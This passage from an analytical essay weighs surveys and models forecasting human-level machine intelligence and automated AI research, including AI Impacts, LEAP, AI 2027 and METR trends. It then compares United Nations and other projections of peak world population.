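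An older poll makes even that trend look less clear. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported a median of 2040 to 2050 for a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence, based on answers from 2012 and 2013. This is close to the latest figure, but their definition was less demanding, since machines only had to do most human professions as well as a typical person. They also polled participants in conferences on artificial general intelligence, who were unlikely to think it impossible.

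*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns of surveys reaching too many people who are optimistic about their field. AI Impacts' sample may instead include too few. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 responses remained after it removed people invited by mistake. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. These staff see the strongest systems first, and in interviews they have been less sceptical of explosive growth than academics. They also have more reason to believe in their employers' products.

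The forecast dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) assume that science continues without serious disruption, which is no longer a safe assumption. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems.

### A panel that predicts its own verdict

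The Forecasting Research Institute questions the same panel of experts repeatedly, whereas AI Impacts surveys different people each time, so a change in AI Impacts' average may only reflect a change in the sample. The institute's median expert expects AI to matter about as much by 2040 as a "technology of the century". Technologies that important have arrived since 1900 without pushing growth in the leading economies far from 2% a year.

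The Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had most closely followed a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%. *Introducing LEAP* originally presented this figure as the probability of the scenario itself, but the institute issued a correction and changed the wording after readers objected.

Two panel members could both answer 23% but expect different things. One thinks there is a 23% chance of progress that the whole panel will call rapid, and that otherwise nobody will. The other is certain that progress will be ambiguous and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid. The second member therefore sees no chance of progress that most experts would recognise as rapid.

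### Dates for AI that builds AI

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that he saw a better than 60% chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028, meaning a system that could plausibly build its own successor. akiranin quotes the forecast in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement now inevitable?*

Clark's event is much narrower than HLMI. It doesn't require an AI system to look after children or repair a pump, so someone could accept both his date of 2028 and the researchers' date of 2042. It also doesn't require AI research to speed up, because an AI system might build its successor without help but take as long as people would.

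Arun Rao, a critic whom akiranin cites, objects that automating pieces of AI research is different from running the whole process of improving a leading model. Anthropic's own index supports him for now, since it placed none of the company's work at the level where AI needs no people. In reply to part of the criticism, akiranin points out that models have repeatedly mastered tests that at first looked impossible. This is a good reason not to treat today's low scores as permanent, but it doesn't show that models will improve in the same way at work that isn't scored.

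A simulation by Tom Davidson and several economists reaches a "singularity" within six years of AI fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. It assumes this automation and does not forecast when it will happen. Seb Krier of Google DeepMind expects energy, the speed of manufacturing robots and slow-moving institutions to hold back such an acceleration even after it begins.

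In September 2026 Clark joined Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and others in a joint warning. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* summarises their paper, which defines an intelligence explosion as years of AI progress compressed into months or less. Fitting three years of progress into three months would take a twelvefold speed-up. METR estimated a speed-up of about twofold for Anthropic in 2026.

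They argue that automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to a field that now has thousands, and that preliminary evidence suggests the feedback could overcome diminishing returns and hard-to-automate tasks. No measurement rules this out, but Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the feedback was still too weak in mid-2026 to sustain an acceleration.

The paper comes closest to giving a date when it remarks that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, notes that the authors wrote in a personal capacity. A simple calculation gives a similar date. A three-month project takes about 500 working hours, which is five doublings from the 16-hour horizon METR measured in spring 2026. AI would reach that length in late 2027 at one doubling every four months, or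 in late 2028 at the slower average pace since 2019. The calculation is subject to all the limits of METR's tasks, including a success rate of only 50%.

Many of these forecasts use the same few sources, mainly METR's trend and Anthropic's reports about itself, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

### AI 2027's method

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, has AI systems overtaking the best human programmers in March 2027. Its *Takeoff Forecast* estimates how quickly further milestones would follow. The forecasters first estimate how long each step would take if people did the research. They then guess how much AI would speed up research at the start and end of the step, and a simulation gradually raises the speed from the first figure to the second.

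The result depends heavily on the guessed speedups. Suppose a step would take people four years. If AI makes research five times as fast at the start of the step and 25 times as fast at the end, the step takes about five months. With speedups of 1.5 and 2, which are closer to METR's estimate for Anthropic, it takes about two years and four months. The method makes the assumptions clear enough to check, but running the simulation doesn't make them more accurate.

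### How earlier AI forecasts turned out

Nobody can yet check the conditional forecasts of what happens two years after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), because HLMI hasn't arrived. Forecasters can be scored only on smaller questions.

The AI Futures Project collected predictions for 2025 and compared them with what happened. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the median forecast was about right on benchmark scores, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. The same forecasters gave a median date of 2030 for AI that is better than people at every cognitive task. This is 12 years earlier than the researchers AI Impacts surveyed expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), partly because HLMI also includes physical work. People who volunteer for such a survey also probably follow AI more closely than most researchers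 and expect more of it.

One good year on benchmarks only modestly supports the 2030 date. A forecaster can predict next year's test scores by extending a trend line, but needs to know which abilities the tests leave out to predict when machines will do all mental work.

In the 2023 survey, researchers gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI would be able to fine-tune a language model (train an existing model further for a particular purpose) on its own. AI agents were doing this routinely by 2026. The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has also moved closer in each survey since 2016, so researchers seem to have been too cautious more often than too bold. This record covers what AI systems can do on a computer, and provides little evidence of how soon they would change factories or world output.

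### Projections of the human population

Demographers have a longer record and disagree less. The latest full United Nations projection, from July 2024, was still in use in 2026. It projects that the world population will pass 10 billion in 2061, peak at about 10.3 billion in 2084 and then decline slightly (Buchholz, 2026, *Global population growth is slowing*). Other forecasters expect an earlier and lower peak.

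| Projection | Peak population | Year of peak |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations, 2024 | 10.3 billion | 2084 |
| Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, 2020 | 9.7 billion | 2064 |
| Wood Mackenzie, 2026 | 8.9 billion | 2053 |

The second row is a forecast by a research institute at the University of Washington, reported in Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Population in 2100 Could be 2 Billion Below UN Projections*. The institute expected 8.8 billion people in 2100, two billion fewer than the United Nations did at the time. The third row is a possibility raised by the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie in *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026), and deserves less weight than a full demographic study.

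The main dispute is over future birth rates in countries where they are already low. In the United Nations' method, very low fertility rates recover a little over time. The Washington researchers expected better schooling for women and easier access to contraception to keep pushing birth rates down.

Recent revisions have favoured the lower population projections. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* put the chance that world population will peak this century at 80%, up from about 30% a decade earlier, mainly because births had fallen quickly in some populous countries. The United Nations had thus expected population growth to last too long, whereas AI researchers have tended to expect change too late.

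All of these projections are far below Andreessen's 50 billion. The highest adds about two billion people in six decades. At its 1968 growth rate, the world's population would grow by that much in about ten years.

The United Nations and the Washington institute both base their projections on past patterns of births, deaths and migration, and neither models advanced AI. The 80% figure covers uncertainty about those patterns, not the chance that machines transform the economy. The projections are therefore a baseline for what happens if AI leaves family life much as it is. If HLMI arrived in 2042, the United Nations' peak would still be more than 40 years away, long enough for children born after HLMI's arrival to have children. Adding AI to the projections would require an assumption about how it changes the number of children people have.
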